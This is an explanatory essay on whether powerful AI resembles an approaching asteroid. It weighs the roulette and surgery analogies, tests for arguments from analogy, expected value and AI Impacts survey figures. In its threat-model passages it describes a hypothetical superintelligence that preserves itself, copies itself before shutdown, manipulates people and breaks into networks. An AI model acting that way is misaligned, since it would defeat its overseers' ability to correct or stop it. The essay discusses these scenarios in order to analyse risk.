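# Comparing Powerful AI to an Approaching Asteroid: When Is a Dangerous Technology Worth Building?

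## What the asteroid comparison says and where it comes from

People who warn about powerful artificial intelligence (AI) often compare it to an asteroid on course for Earth. They argue that AI, like an asteroid, could end human life, and that since humanity would try to stop the asteroid, it should try to stop or redirect AI. Their main concern is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. No one has built it yet. Others reply that a large asteroid offers only destruction, whereas AI may cure diseases and end poverty, so stopping AI would mean giving up those possible benefits. People who agree on how dangerous AI is can therefore still disagree about whether to build it.

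By late 2026 this is a practical question, because AI systems write software and carry out long technical tasks with little supervision. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had advanced "drastically fast" since about the summer and that developers must slow down. Leaders of three rival laboratories endorsed his essay within nine hours (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia oppose a coordinated slowdown (Huamani, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026). Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry that same month and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*). In a speech in early December, Senator Bernie Sanders urged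 the US Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence (Giella, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, 2026).

### Tegmark's essay of April 2023

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the comparison its best-known form in an opinion essay for TIME magazine, *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI* (2023). A month earlier, the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, had published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The essay opens with a thought experiment in which astronomers discover a large asteroid heading for Earth, and half of them think it has at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. One would expect humanity to try to deflect it.

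Tegmark then compares AI to the asteroid. In a 2022 survey, he writes, half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction, but the most influential responses have been "denial, mockery, and resignation". This is an appeal to consistency. If experts' estimate of a 10% chance of extinction would justify a mission to deflect an asteroid, the same estimate from AI researchers should justify a comparable effort against dangerous AI, unless someone can identify a relevant difference between the cases.

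In the comparison, deflecting the asteroid stands for preventing or redirecting dangerous AI, but Tegmark uses the idea loosely. He sometimes writes of preventing superintelligence from arriving and sometimes of steering AI in a safer direction, while the measure he actually defends is a six-month pause. These are very different proposals. Unlike a deflected asteroid, a redirected technology still arrives, perhaps later and in a safer form, so listeners need to ask which proposal the speaker wants.

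The comparison is older than Tegmark's essay. Two years earlier, the economist Daron Acemoglu had opened his article *Artificial superintelligence beyond our control poses great risk* (Acemoglu, 2021) with the asteroid, about 10 kilometres across, that struck what is now Mexico and ended the age of the dinosaurs. Campanella (2024) later likened the emergence of an intelligence that could marginalize humanity to a future asteroid strike, to argue that such an event is plausible. Tegmark added the idea of using the asteroid to test how people react to a warning.

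Tegmark writes mostly about extinction. Many writers on the subject use a wider term, existential catastrophe, which covers both human extinction and any permanent loss of most of what humanity could have become. A world in which people survive under machines they can never again overrule would count. Tegmark also considers this outcome when he asks whether it would be progress to lose control of our destiny as factory-farmed cows have lost control of theirs.

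### Thirteen responses to the warning

The rest of the essay lists thirteen responses to the rise of AI, each of which Tegmark rewrites as a remark about an approaching asteroid. "There is no asteroid" stands for the belief that superintelligence is impossible because real intelligence can exist only in brains. Tegmark answers that intelligence is a matter of processing information, which both carbon and silicon atoms can do. Cal Newport, a computer scientist, gives a more careful version of the denial in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026). He allows that superintelligent machines may be possible, but argues that no one knows how to build them and that simply enlarging today's language models will not be nearly enough. Tegmark's answer does not address this argument, since Newport does not claim that only brains can think.

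Tegmark gives a better reply to Newport under two other headings, "The asteroid will stop before hitting us" and "The asteroid will almost stop". These address people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and do most of the intellectual work that humans do, but think progress will then stall or slow to a crawl. Tegmark cites the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The argument doesn't depend on the later machines being language models. Tegmark points out that humans multiplied their own powers by inventing printing, universities and computers, without growing bigger brains. Newport regards this kind of self-improvement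 as a futurist trope from the 1960s that lets people avoid the technical questions. The two men disagree about whether AI systems can do the research that would produce their successors, a question they could settle with evidence about AI but not with facts about asteroids.

"It won't hit us for a long time" was a common view in 2016, when the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Tegmark replies that other experts have shortened their forecasts. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, had thought general-purpose AI was 20 to 50 years away, but by 2023 he thought it might take 20 years or less. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), an earlier catalogue of reasons for dismissing the danger, lists the same objection as "Too Far" and replies that it ignores the possibility that AI will arrive sooner.

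Two of the responses offer reassurance. Tegmark answers "We'll be fine even if the asteroid hits us" by saying that a superintelligence could kill everyone without malice. Humans drove the West African black rhino extinct because they were smarter than the rhinos and had other uses for their habitat and horns. The danger is a very capable system whose goals differ from ours, and researchers call the work of making AI's goals match human ones "alignment". Tegmark answers "We've already taken all necessary precautions" by listing four things that conventional wisdom said not to do with powerful AI: teach it to write code, connect it to the internet, let outside programmers build on it freely, and start an arms race. He writes that the industry had done all four by 2023.

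Other responses concern what people should talk about. One is that "mentioning the asteroid distracts from more pressing problems", such as bias, surveillance, job losses and other harms that AI can do before it becomes superintelligent. Tegmark wants more work on all of these, but adds that nobody would stay silent about a real asteroid to keep attention on climate change. He attributes another response, "Don't talk about the asteroid", to companies' fear of regulation and researchers' fear of losing funding.

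The remaining remarks are reasons for letting the asteroid hit, from people who accept that it is coming. "Let's make the asteroid hit the U.S. first" is Tegmark's parody of the argument that America must beat China to superintelligence. He doubts that a six-month pause would change the outcome, and calls the contest a suicide race whose only winner would be the machine. His doubt is reasonable for six months but weaker for a long pause. Amodei concedes, in a passage that Berkowitz quotes, that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their present lead. Tegmark answers "We deserve getting hit by an asteroid" by saying that misanthropes have no right to doom everyone else. "Asteroids are the natural next stage of cosmic life" rests on the assumption that the machines would be worthy heirs, but he thinks they would probably lack anything like human consciousness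 or compassion. He thinks "It's inevitable, so let's not try to avoid it" is the surest way to fail.

### The comet worth mining

The remaining response is "Don't deflect the asteroid, because it's valuable". People who say this may accept that superintelligence is coming and could kill everyone, but still oppose preventing it because of the benefits it would bring if humanity survived. Better forecasts of the danger would not by themselves settle the disagreement, because these people are weighing the danger against those benefits.

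Tegmark remarks that the same thing happens in *Don't Look Up*, the Adam McKay satire from which he took his title. The film is about a comet, and McKay meant it as an allegory of climate change. A doctoral student, Kate Dibiasky, discovers the comet, and her adviser calculates that it will strike in about six months and is large enough to cause mass extinction. The president ignores them until she needs a distraction from a scandal, then launches spacecraft to knock the comet off course with nuclear weapons. The launch succeeds, but she soon orders the spacecraft to turn back because Peter Isherwell, a technology billionaire and one of her largest donors, has found that the comet contains minerals worth trillions of dollars.

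Isherwell's company plans to break the comet into pieces and recover them from the ocean, using technology that no independent scientist has reviewed. Some people look forward to the mining jobs, some fear the comet, and some deny that it exists. A rival mission by Russia, India and China explodes at launch, Isherwell's machines fail, and the comet hits. Netflix later invited climate experts to write happier endings, which appear in Netflix Tudum's *How Does ‘Don’t Look Up’ End?* (2022). In the ending by Christiana Figueres, a former head of the United Nations climate secretariat, the whole world votes, and 40% still choose mining.

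The film makes the case for exploiting the valuable comet look absurd, partly by the way it sets up the choice. Its scientists put the chance of collision at 99.78%, as the review in Physics World notes, so survival depends entirely on an untested scheme. Tegmark's figure is a 10% chance of extinction, which leaves a large chance that AI arrives and people live to enjoy it. The benefits differ too, so laughing at Isherwell's plan doesn't answer Amodei's argument for AI. Isherwell wants terbium, osmium and dysprosium for computers and phones, according to Netflix Tudum's *'Don't Look Up'*. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of an illness for which a cure came only a few years later.

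Tegmark agrees that superintelligence, if aligned, might end disease and poverty and help humanity flourish for billions of years, on Earth and far beyond. He objects that researchers have no trustworthy plan for aligning it and need more time to find one. This is a reason to delay superintelligence but not to give it up forever, and it leaves open how long a delay would be justified when it also postpones the benefits. Claims about the size of those benefits need evidence, as claims about the danger do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts AI's great potential more than he argues for it.

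### Three claims in one image

The asteroid comparison can carry three claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

The most familiar claim is that the danger deserves an urgent response. This requires only that the catastrophe would be very large, that its probability is not negligible, and that something can be done. It does not require the much darker forecast of Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), who expect in *The Problem* that humanity will go extinct if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. In *Don't Look Up*, some characters seize on the slight doubt about the collision, and some people dismiss superintelligence because they cannot picture it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) replies that being hard to imagine does not make a threat improbable. People could hardly have imagined viruses before modern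 medicine, and biological warfare has since become a real risk.

A second claim is that the object may be worth having. This is compatible with urgency. Amodei thinks both that abandoning AI would deprive people of its benefits and that building it too fast is reckless. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he adds that the probability of disaster, unlike the odds of a dice throw, depends on how developers build the systems and how societies govern them. One hoped-for benefit, mentioned in *AI Risk Skepticism*, is that a safe superintelligence would help to solve every other threat to human survival.

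The means of protection may also be dangerous. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned that a system able to push asteroids away from Earth could also push them towards it. For AI, Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that much well-intentioned alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. If he is right, more safety research would not necessarily reduce the danger, and one has to ask what else the research makes possible.

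### Expected value and the baseline

Weighing a valuable object against the danger it brings requires some way of adding up uncertain outcomes. The usual one is expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then add the results. Suppose that a small asteroid rich in metal will come down near a town. There is a 90% chance that it lands harmlessly and the town gains $20 million from the metal. There is a 10% chance that it destroys the town, a loss of $300 million. In millions of dollars, the expected value of letting it come is

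(0.9 × 20) − (0.1 × 300) = 18 − 30 = −12.

If deflection is free and leaves the town unchanged, its value is zero, which is better than an expected loss of $12 million. By this measure the town should deflect the asteroid, even though the most likely result of letting it come is a gain.

Valuing deflection at zero, however, assumes that the town loses nothing if the asteroid never arrives. For a technology, this baseline is what would happen if nobody built it. Suppose a flood will soon do $15 million of damage unless the town builds a dam, the town can pay for the dam only with the asteroid's metal, and the $20 million is what remains after it has paid. Deflecting the asteroid now means a certain loss of $15 million, which is worse than the expected loss of $12 million if it comes. The town should therefore let it come, even though the asteroid is as dangerous as before.

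Disputes about AI often depend on the baseline in the same way, although there is no agreed monetary value for an existential catastrophe. When Amodei explains why Anthropic builds AI, he names two things that might happen otherwise. People might go without the technology and continue to die of diseases it could have cured, or authoritarian governments might build it instead, in which case abstaining would not remove the danger. The asteroid comparison suggests a more comfortable baseline than either, in which the asteroid misses and life goes on as before.

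## Testing the fit: asteroid, Russian roulette or risky surgery

The asteroid is one of several analogies for powerful AI. Some who warn against superintelligence compare building it to playing Russian roulette. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), compares it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. A listener who pictures the revolver will want to refuse, and one who pictures the operation may want to go ahead, even if both accept the same estimate of the danger. Philosophers have developed tests for arguments from analogy, mostly using examples from science, mathematics and law.

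### How an argument from analogy works

To argue from analogy is to infer that two things known to be alike in some respects are also alike in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from Thomas Reid, who argued in 1785 that other planets might support life because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun, receive its light and turn on an axis, and several have moons. The Earth is the "source" of this comparison, the case people already understand, and a planet such as Mars is the "target".

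The philosopher of science Mary Hesse set out such arguments in two columns, one for the source and one for the target. She called the resemblances between the columns horizontal relations, such as the Earth and Mars both having moons. Vertical relations connect features within a column, such as whether having a moon helps a planet support life. Reid listed many resemblances but gave little reason to think they had anything to do with life, so his argument is weak.

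Simply counting resemblances therefore doesn't work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, in which the relation "has the same colour as" between swans follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with" between lines. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but the shared rules give us no reason to think that congruent lines do too.

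Counting differences fails too, as British court cases show. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a customer who had fallen ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The manufacturer owed a duty of care because the customer had no opportunity to examine the drink first. Courts extended the principle to a firm whose careless repair made a lift collapse, but refused to apply it to a crane that had injured a workman, because he could examine the crane and knew that it was defective. A lift looks much more like a crane than like a bottle, but the judges considered only whether the injured person had been able to examine the thing that caused the harm, because the duty depended on that.

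Hesse required that the vertical relations be causal and that the two cases have no essential difference. According to the encyclopedia, these conditions are too strict, partly because they would exclude good arguments in mathematics and because what counts as essential depends on the conclusion. In 2010, the philosopher Paul Bartha proposed two more flexible tests. First, anyone who argues from an analogy must show how the shared features are connected with the conclusion in the source. Second, there must be reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, which means the two cases have no "critical disanalogy", a difference that would break the connection.

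The asteroid comparison is used to recommend an action, so it should be tested by the reasons for acting rather than by physical causes. People would try to deflect a large asteroid because it could kill everyone, the chance of a collision is not negligible, and a mission might work. The asteroid's age and composition have no bearing on that decision. A difference between AI and an asteroid therefore defeats Tegmark's appeal to consistency if it removes one of these reasons, but not otherwise.

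Even a good analogy may show only that an idea deserves serious attention, as Charles Darwin said of his comparison between natural selection and the breeding of domestic animals. The asteroid analogy can show that the danger from AI deserves such attention, but it cannot establish how likely that danger is. Tegmark's 10% comes from a survey of researchers, and the analogy does not affect its credibility.

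### AI and an asteroid, feature by feature

| Feature | Large asteroid | Powerful AI | What the difference affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Natural | People make it | Whether people can design the danger out, or decline to build |
| Timing | One impact, on a date that astronomers can calculate | Probably many advances, perhaps with sudden jumps | Whether people get chances to correct mistakes |
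| Predictability | Follows known physical laws | No comparable theory exists | How far to trust a stated probability |
| Behaviour | Has no goals and does not react | May pursue goals and resist interference | Whether a late intervention can succeed |
| Use along the way | None | Already does valuable work | Who loses if development stops |
| How to stop it | Somebody must act | Everyone able to build it must refrain | How much cooperation it takes |

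An asteroid is much more predictable than powerful AI. Astronomers can calculate its path from the laws of motion and refine their estimate with further observation. AI developers have no comparable method. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, point out that leading models have shown abilities that were hard to predict, and that tools for explaining a model's inner workings can give plausible but misleading answers. This makes it harder to state the odds with confidence, but it does not remove the reason to act, because the danger may be greater than estimated as well as smaller.

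An asteroid does not react to an approaching spacecraft. Bensinger and colleagues think that superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals, and Tegmark adds that with almost any open-ended goal it would try to preserve itself and gather resources. It might copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to switch it off. In this respect the asteroid comparison understates the danger, at least to people who expect to intervene late. But the difference also gives grounds for hope, since a system that pursues goals, unlike an asteroid, could in principle pursue good ones.

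Unlike an asteroid strike, the arrival of AI may be gradual. Bostrom allows that there may be no single moment when anyone "launches" superintelligence, although he thinks his reasoning also applies to a slower process. Some critics of the warnings about AI find this reassuring. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct their argument as a series of checkpoints at which people could still change course. One version comes from Blake Richards and his co-authors, who wrote in 2023 that an early superintelligence would depend on people for energy and computer chips, and so would have reason to keep them alive until machines ran the whole economy. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off.

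Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could make money on financial markets, manipulate people and break into military networks, so checkpoints after its arrival offer little protection. Their reply follows from the definition of superintelligence, which includes persuasion and planning. It is weaker for a system that surpasses people in only some fields. If AI passes through such a stage slowly, people may be able to learn from its failures, provided they use the time. A single asteroid impact would not give them that chance.

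AI is also useful before it becomes dangerous. No one's income depends on an asteroid staying on course, but many people have a financial stake in AI. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, reports that analysts expected American capital spending on AI to exceed $600 billion that year. If development stops, customers and investors lose something immediately, well before anyone knows whether the danger was real. These losses do not weaken the case for stopping if the danger is great enough, but they give many people a motive to doubt it.

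### "Nobody builds an asteroid"

The most serious objection to the comparison is that an asteroid comes whether people want it or not, while AI exists only because people build it. They can therefore avoid the danger by building it differently or not building it at all. People who make this point draw opposite lessons from it.

Some infer that engineers can design the danger out. The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, wrote that one can always imagine a malevolent, all-powerful and tamperproof "Doomsday Computer", and that the solution is simple: "don't build one". He is objecting to a particular kind of machine, and nobody has to build a computer with universal power that cannot be switched off. *Max Tegmark's new Time article*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, predicted that someone like Yann LeCun, then Meta's leading AI researcher, would find it much harder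 to answer the asteroid comparison with a parallel from aviation. But a critic can still use that parallel by pointing out that AI, like an aeroplane, has designers.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, also hopes to make AI safe by design, but he is far more worried than Pinker. In 2016 he founded a research centre that, Bove reports, advocates "provably beneficial" AI. He thinks companies and governments are a long way from achieving it.

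People can make things they cannot control, such as traffic jams and financial crises. To control AI systems, developers must understand them well enough to choose how they behave, and today they train models whose workings they only partly understand. In *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023), the lawyer and philosopher Tam Hunt and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argue that even if programmers made an AI benevolent, a superintelligent version could reprogram itself or persuade people to reprogram it. They compare this to the way humans have learned to care about strangers although evolution equipped them to favour their own families. Good design might therefore not last, but it need not fail, because a system that truly had good goals would have a reason to keep them.

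Others draw the opposite lesson, that people should not build superintelligence. Yampolskiy argues in The Great Simplification's podcast episode *Don’t Build Gods* that a controllable superintelligence is impossible, so the only safe course is not to make one. An interviewee in The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025) said that history contradicts the idea that any technology promising profit and power is bound to appear. Tegmark himself replaces the asteroid with a cliff in the last lines of his essay, where humanity is racing towards the edge but still has time to slow down and change course. The cliff fits both AI and Tegmark's proposed pause better than the asteroid does, because a cliff stays where it is and the danger comes from the people who keep driving towards it.

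Refraining from building superintelligence is technically easier than deflecting an asteroid, but it may be harder politically. A single successful mission would protect everyone from an asteroid, even people who denied that it existed, whereas restraint over AI works only if everyone able to build superintelligence holds back. Swoboda and colleagues regard the decision whether to build as the most promising checkpoint, but it depends on people recognising a dangerous system before they finish it and then cooperating to forbid it. They are doubtful about the cooperation because no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause requested by the open letter of 2023. Rival laboratories' support for Amodei's call for a slowdown in 2026 is a better sign, although endorsing a slowdown is much easier than carrying one out.

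The human origin of AI does not weaken the call for an urgent response. If a mining company as well as gravity were pushing the asteroid towards Earth, it would be just as deadly, and people could also make the company stop. By Bartha's tests, the human origin of AI is therefore a critical disanalogy for the belief that AI will arrive on a fixed date whatever anyone decides, but not for the conclusion that the response should be urgent. It also makes "deflection" a poor word for the response, which may be a decision to do less.

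### Russian roulette

In Russian roulette, a player who loads one round into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder and fires at his own head has a one in six chance of dying. Hunt and Yampolskiy think building superintelligence is worse, and they compare even "safer" AI to a revolver "with a live round in almost every chamber".

Their estimate rests on an argument that nobody can control a superintelligence. To control it, people would have to explain and predict its choices, and check that they had done both correctly. Today's systems are too opaque for this, and anyone who could predict exactly how a superintelligence would reach its goals would have to be as intelligent as it is. It is doubtful that near-certain disaster follows. A chess player who cannot predict a strong program's moves can still predict that it will win, so someone might know that a system will do good without knowing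 how. Hunt and Yampolskiy also demand more than "probabilistic confidence" that AI is safe, a standard nothing could meet, since they concede that people have no more than that even in mathematical proofs. Their argument gives a reason to doubt guarantees of control, but it doesn't show that building a superintelligence is like playing Russian roulette with almost every chamber loaded.

The Russian roulette comparison favours refusing mainly because a player who declines can go home unharmed, however many rounds are in the gun. Hunt and Yampolskiy similarly assume that waiting does little harm when they write that "there's no hurry to develop superintelligence" and call for a pause. They do not discuss the people who might die of curable diseases in the meantime. They could defend their assumption, since they follow the philosopher Toby Ord in counting humanity's whole likely future, which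 could last for billions of years. On that view, a delay of a few decades matters little compared with the future it might save. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive has no such reason to dismiss the harm of waiting.

Russell uses the same image for another purpose. In a remark Bove quotes, he told a news agency in February 2026 that governments are letting companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". He objects that the companies are pointing the gun at other people. This objection would hold even if refusing to play had drawbacks, because it depends on who may accept a risk on behalf of everyone. As a picture of the danger itself, though, roulette doesn't suit Russell's own programme, because he has spent years working towards AI that people could safely use, and nobody tries to invent a safer version of roulette.

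### Risky surgery

Bostrom rejects the Russian roulette comparison. He asks the reader to imagine a patient with advanced coronary artery disease, a narrowing of the vessels that supply the heart. Without an operation, the patient can expect to live several more months. The chance of a fatal heart attack on any one day is small, but it rises gradually and adds up. Bypass surgery carries a much higher risk of immediate death, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many years of life in better health.

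Several considerations affect whether and when to operate. A cautious patient will demand better odds than a bold one. Someone who cares little about the distant future will put less value on the added years. Waiting may be better if a more skilful surgeon will soon be available and the patient can survive until then. The operation is worth more if the disease has made life miserable as well as short. Bostrom thinks each has a clear parallel in the decision whether and when to introduce superintelligence.

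In Bostrom's comparison, the disease stands for the ordinary human condition. He writes that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, or about 62 million a year. Superintelligence might cure those diseases and reverse ageing. The AI critics Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that everyone will die if nobody builds it. A world without superintelligence also faces other threats to its survival, and he expects new technologies to add to them. People are therefore choosing between two dangerous paths, whereas a roulette player can safely go home. From this starting point, Bostrom calculates that even a very high risk of catastrophe can be worth accepting.

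Bostrom's correction of the roulette comparison is sound but limited. People in a world without superintelligence are still in danger, and an argument against building it should count the lives it might have saved. But he concludes that refusing to build it is like leaving a fatal disease untreated, which is a much stronger claim than that refusing has drawbacks.

### The same gamble with a different baseline

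The difference between Russian roulette and risky surgery comes almost entirely from the baseline, which is what happens if the person refuses. Suppose someone offers a healthy thirty-year-old woman a million dollars to play one round of Russian roulette with a six-chambered revolver. She should refuse, because she can expect to live another fifty years if she does. Now suppose she has a disease that will kill her within a week, and the prize is the only cure. Playing gives her five chances in six of a long life, and most people would now think it reasonable to pull the trigger, even though the gun and the bullet are the same.

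Someone who will be killed for refusing to play Russian roulette might still play with five rounds in the cylinder, because one chance in six of surviving is better than none. If refusing to build powerful AI really is fatal, even Hunt and Yampolskiy's very high estimate of the risk is not enough to decide whether to build it. The surgery comparison also depends on what happens without the risky step. A bypass operation that kills one patient in six may be a sensible choice for someone with months to live, but no responsible surgeon would perform it on a person with a healthy heart.

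The comparisons differ in what happens if people do nothing. In the roulette and surgery comparisons, superintelligence stays unbuilt. In the asteroid comparison, it arrives unless somebody intervenes, which suits a world in which companies will go on building it unless someone stops them. But a successful deflection preserves the same ordinary life that the roulette player returns to. The asteroid and roulette comparisons therefore both imply that superintelligence should not be built, and they differ only in whether preventing it takes effort.

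Anyone who uses one of these images has therefore already assumed how dangerous life without superintelligence would be. A serious risk of extinction looks absurd if that life would be safe but may look worth taking if it would be fatal, so the image seems to prove a conclusion that depends on the assumption. A listener can test the assumption by asking what would happen to the player who declines, the patient who refuses surgery, or a world that the asteroid misses, and then whether there is evidence that the same would happen to a world without superintelligence.

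### Is humanity a dying patient?

Bostrom's patient is a poor comparison for most people alive today. The patient has months to live and cannot wait long for a better surgeon, but Bostrom calculates that the average person has about 40 years left and so can wait. A closer medical parallel would be a healthy adult considering a dangerous operation to prevent the illnesses of old age, and most such people would want to know what the surgeons expect to learn in the next ten years. The original comparison is accurate for the very old and the gravely ill, and Bostrom points out that they have the most to gain from an early attempt.

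Humanity as a whole is not dying the way its members are. About 170,000 people die each day, and about twice as many are born. The dead have always left behind children, languages and unfinished work that others take up. If superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to carry on. Building it would therefore risk the species to treat a condition that kills individuals. No hospital operation is closely equivalent, because a patient who dies in surgery leaves the rest of the world alive.

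Bostrom's calculations treat a 10% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of one person in ten, because each person alive today faces the same risk either way. He notes that the probability of doom in his calculations could also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. Many people would find both prospects appalling but would still regard the loss of all future generations as a further harm of extinction.

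Bostrom's answer is that he never meant to count that harm here. The paper adopts a person-affecting view, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. He opens the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* by noting that other important factors would bear on which timing is best all things considered. He is also a little more cautious there, calling it "plausible" that people can expect to live longer if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, where the working paper has "clear". These limits are easily lost when someone repeats only the image of the patient. Bostrom could add that humanity is ill too, since it faces the threat of other catastrophes, but the size of that threat is uncertain, which makes it very different from a diagnosis of death within months.

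A patient also chooses for himself whether to have an operation. The mathematician Olle Häggström makes this objection in *Full speed ahead*, a reply to Bostrom in which he insists on informed consent. Häggström doesn't oppose all paternalism, but he does not favour giving people radically longer lives at a 95% risk of killing everybody. A surgeon who thought an operation was in a patient's interest would still have to ask, and people who prefer their present lives to Bostrom's gamble might not be confused about what is good for them.

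Surgeons have performed the same operation thousands of times, so they can tell a patient how many people have died during it, and they have learned from those deaths. A Russian roulette player can count the chambers, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's orbit. Estimates of the odds for AI need a different basis, because no one has ever built a superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues also warn that humanity may get only one chance to deal with the danger correctly.

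## Judging the probability of catastrophe

Tegmark asks for the same response to powerful AI as to an approaching asteroid because experts put the chance of catastrophe from each at 10% or more. Astronomers calculate their figure from measurements, whereas AI researchers estimate theirs by weighing arguments about machines that nobody has built.

### How astronomers calculate an impact probability

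An observing station in Chile reported asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, according to Smithsonian Magazine. It is about 60 metres across, large enough to devastate a city but far too small to endanger humanity.

Astronomers started with a few measurements of a faint dot moving against the stars. As ExplorersWeb's *So What Happened to That 'Killer' Asteroid?* explains, every such measurement contains some error, so many slightly different orbits fit the data. Astronomers calculate where each orbit would put the asteroid on a future date, in this case 22 December 2032. The impact probability is the share of those orbits in which the asteroid hits Earth, with more weight on the orbits that fit the observations best.

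The estimated probability of an asteroid impact often rises before it drops to zero. As a simplified example, suppose the asteroid could cross Earth's path anywhere along a line a million kilometres long, with every point equally likely. Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so it covers 1.3% of the line. New observations then shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres. If Earth is still on it, the probability rises to 3.2%, although the asteroid has not changed course. Further observations shorten the line to 50,000 kilometres. Most likely the line no longer includes Earth, and the probability falls to zero. If it still did, the probability would rise to about 25%.

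The estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth followed this course. It climbed to 3.1%, or 1 in 32, according to Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all*. NASA cut its estimate to 1.5% the next day and soon afterwards to 0.28%, once a bright full moon had stopped interfering with the telescopes. By the end of February 2025 it was down to 0.004%, according to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025). Estimates by the European Space Agency (ESA) peaked at 2.8% and then fell to 0.001%. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) called this "an expected and understood pattern".

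The estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon in 2032 also rose, from 1.7% to 4.3%, before new observations ruled out an impact. Astronomers found the asteroid again with the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026 and calculated that it will miss the Moon by about 22,900 kilometres, according to AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026). They also ruled out any collision with Earth for the next 100 years.

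Officials knew how to respond to each stage. NASA formally notifies other US agencies and international planetary defence bodies when the probability of an impact exceeds 1%. Davide Farnocchia, a NASA asteroid specialist, told the journalist Billings that it was premature to talk seriously about deflection, because further observations would probably rule out an impact.

### Where "half of AI researchers" comes from

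Tegmark's figure for AI comes from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), which the research group AI Impacts ran that summer. The group reports that it wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and received 738 responses, some of them partial, for a response rate of 17%.

Two of the results fit Tegmark's description. One question concerned "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers had to assume that such machines "will at some point exist" and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Of the 559 who answered, 48% gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance, and a quarter gave it zero. The median answer was 5%.

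The other result comes from a question that only 162 people answered, about the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 10%.

Neither question was limited to extinction. One also covered permanent disempowerment, which people could survive, and the other covered "extremely bad" outcomes, which is vaguer still. The small number of answers to the second question is a lesser problem, because AI Impacts chose at random who would see it. The small sample makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it towards pessimists.

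The results could still be biased by who chose to reply. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to one of the surveys. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she suggests that junior researchers and people keen to be heard are more likely to answer. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that its invitations did not mention risk and that it paid participants. In 2023 it also looked separately at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate for the probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as everyone else's. Alarmed volunteers therefore do not explain the result, although AI Impacts cannot know what the people who never replied would have said.

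### Later surveys and the effect of wording

AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023 with 2,778 authors from six publication venues, 15% of those it contacted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports both surveys.

| What researchers estimated | 2022: answers, median, mean | 2023: answers, median, mean |
|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 559, 5%, 14% | 2,704, 5%, 9% |
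| AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 149, 5%, 15.7% | 1,321, 5%, 16.2% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 162, 10%, 20.5% | 661, 10%, 19.4% |
| AI causes it within 100 years | Not asked | 655, 5%, 14.4% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Tegmark's "half" is fairly close to the newer data, in which between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

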